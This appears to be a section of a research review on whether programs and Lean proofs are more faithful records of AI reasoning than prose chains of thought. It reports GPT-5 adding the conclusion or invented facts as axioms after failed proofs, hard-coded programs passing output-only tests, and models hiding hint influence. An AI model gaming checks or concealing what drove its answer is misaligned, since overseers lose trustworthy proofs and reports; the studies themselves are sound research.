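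A reader can delete every comment from a program and still have the code that produced the answer. That code can be compared with the explanation in the comments, a check that a prose chain of reasoning doesn't allow. But this works only if the code contains the reasoning. On MATH500, many of GPT-4o-mini's No Logic programs solved the problem in comments and then returned the result, so deleting the comments would leave only a number.

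### Right answers from wrong programs

The fourth objection is that a right answer doesn't show that the program is right. In Amonkar and colleagues' experiment, all 26 hard-coded programs that copied a correct answer passed, because the test checked only outputs. In Al-Khalili and colleagues' study, StarCoder2's No Logic programs for ASDiv were right 61.5% of the time, more often than its programs that called a mathematical library (48%). The paper suggests that the model had memorized answers. Another possible explanation is that the model skipped the working mainly on easy problems.

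A defender can reply that a wrong program still accurately records the calculation that produced the answer. The vial program that pools leftovers within each day prints 30 for a bad reason, but a reviewer can find that reason in its last line. However, the guarantee doesn't make anyone look for it, and reviewers have less reason to look when the answer is right.

### Changing the translation to complete a proof

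A model that has to prove its answer could change the translation until the proof works. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* looked for this behaviour in Lean, which checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms (the statements a proof may assume) but can't check whether the axioms match the original text. A model that writes the axioms can therefore make almost anything provable.

The study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO set and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem has several premises and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The researchers repeated each condition three times.

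In the first part, the model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof in one pass, under three conditions:

- In the baseline, it could choose any answer.
- In the "directed" condition, it had to try to prove the conclusion true in one run and false in another. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs.
- The "nudged" condition was the same, but the prompt added that a literal translation might not be enough, and gave no example of a model admitting failure.

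The researchers found no sign of systematic gaming. Between 87% and 99% of outputs compiled. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of the "true" and "false" answers were right, and the models answered "uncertain" on 27% to 43% of problems. When the models had to prove something that didn't follow from the premises, they usually reported failure. Both proofs succeeded in at least one run on 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition. After the researchers excluded eight problems with contradictory premises or a wrong label, the count fell to between zero and four.

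These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 124 cases in which a compiled proof had led to a wrong answer, and found the translation faithful in 95 of them. But a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so many of those 95 cases must have another cause, such as a faulty answer key or a mistake by the judge. The nudge may also have had some effect, since the judge found 17 of 49 translations unfaithful in the nudged condition, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions.

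In the second part, the model first wrote the axioms and the conclusion, with a placeholder for the proof. It then received that file and the original text, and had to add a proof without changing anything else. Accuracy fell from 70–87% in the baseline to 59–76%.

GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts (12%). Comparing the files from the two stages revealed them. The judge classified 105 of the cases, leaving out two from faulty problems:

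| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| A common-sense fact that the text doesn't state | 17 |
| An invented fact | 13 |
| A statement that contradicts the other axioms | 12 |
| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| A faithful addition | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts. On 73 problems, it added axioms in some runs but not in others. It needed an average of 2.06 proof attempts when it added axioms and 1.31 when it didn't. The ban on changes was also only an instruction, and the model could break it because it had to return the whole file. A system could enforce the ban by accepting only the proof and inserting it into the original file.

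DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two attempts. Its errors were mistranslated premises in the first stage, which put the same mistake in both files, so comparing them did not expose it. The study gives no rate for these errors, and any count would omit undetected ones.

One problem shows both patterns. A premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting a win in the host city with a win at the Games. In simplified form, the two models wrote:

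```lean
-- GPT-5
axiom premise : WonMostInPlace US Tokyo
axiom extra   : WonMostAtEvent US LastOlympics    -- added in the second stage
theorem goal  : WonMostAtEvent US LastOlympics := extra

-- DeepSeek-R1
axiom premise : WonMost US LastOlympics           -- the text says "in Tokyo"
theorem goal  : WonMost US LastOlympics := premise
```

GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, then added the conclusion as an axiom. But it recognized that the axiom wasn't legitimate and answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premise as the conclusion. Its answer, "true", was correct, and the judge missed the error. The sign of this error was in DeepSeek-R1's prose trace, where it wrote that reading the premise this way "would make the theorem trivial".

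In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It explained this reading in its trace, and again the judge missed it. In both cases, an auditor with only the Lean file would have lacked the best clue to what went wrong.

### How well prose chains reveal what influenced the answer

The usual way to test whether a prose chain of thought is faithful is to plant a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain should mention the hint.

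*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, 41,832 runs in total. The five kinds that added text to the question changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

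| Hint | Cases | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% |

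The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a user who sees only the final response would usually miss the hint's influence.

These rates depend on the method. A second way of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Yanda Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 test Young adapted, had found much lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new test. Young suggests that the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, which would make the chains look less faithful than they were.

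Other researchers have looked for unfaithful chains without planting anything. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 chains from four models on logic, factual, math and biology questions. They considered 389 (33%) unfaithful, including 185 of the 790 that gave a right answer. About 42% of the unfaithful chains seemed to justify an answer the model had already chosen. Most of the others had breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps.

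The experts based these labels on visible signs because they couldn't observe the model's internal reasoning. A model may carry out a step internally without writing it down, and a chain of reasoning that reads smoothly may be entirely made up. Jacovi and Goldberg raised this problem about human judgements of faithfulness.

Two papers report earlier signs that a model has settled on an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple statistical probe can read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the chain of thought begins. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) estimates that models write 52% to 75% of their reasoning on MATH-500 after they have committed to an answer. On HumanEval, where the answer is itself a Python function, the figure is 85% to 88%, which the paper attributes to the routine detail that remains once a model has chosen an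 approach. These findings are not specific to prose, so a model could also know its answer before it writes a program, even if the answer appears nowhere in the visible text.

### Why the results for programs and prose aren't comparable

Jia and colleagues' three conditions for a faithful chain make the difference clearer. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain and *A* the answer.

- Sufficiency means that the chain largely determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty *H*(*A* | *C*) is low.
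- Completeness means that someone who knows the chain would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0.
- Necessity means that the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain can change the answer.

Now let *C* be a program and *A* the result it prints. All three conditions hold automatically, because the interpreter receives only the program and always prints the same result. They hold for the correct vial program, for the four faulty ones, and for this one:

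```python
print(30)
```

By this standard, every program is a perfectly faithful record of its output. For prose, researchers have to measure whether the conditions hold. Studies of programs measure other things, such as whether the code copies an answer from the trace or whether the axioms match the text.

The percentages also have different denominators. Young's result implies that 30% of chains contained no acknowledgment of the hint, counting only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Amonkar and colleagues' 9% is a share of all the programs that ran, with no attempt to mislead the model. One study also used multiple-choice questions, while the other used scheduling problems and puzzles. The two figures therefore don't show that programs are three times as faithful as prose.

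A fair comparison would give the same model the same problems and hints, and have it answer once in prose and once with a program. None of the studies of programs described here did this. Suppose the vial problem included the sentence "A colleague thinks the answer is 28", and the hint led the model to write:

```python
days = 17 - 3                # prints 28
```

The program would run correctly and print 28. It would show every step of the calculation but not mention the colleague, so it would be unfaithful by the test for prose chains. A reviewer could still find the missing day, but would not learn why the model left it out.
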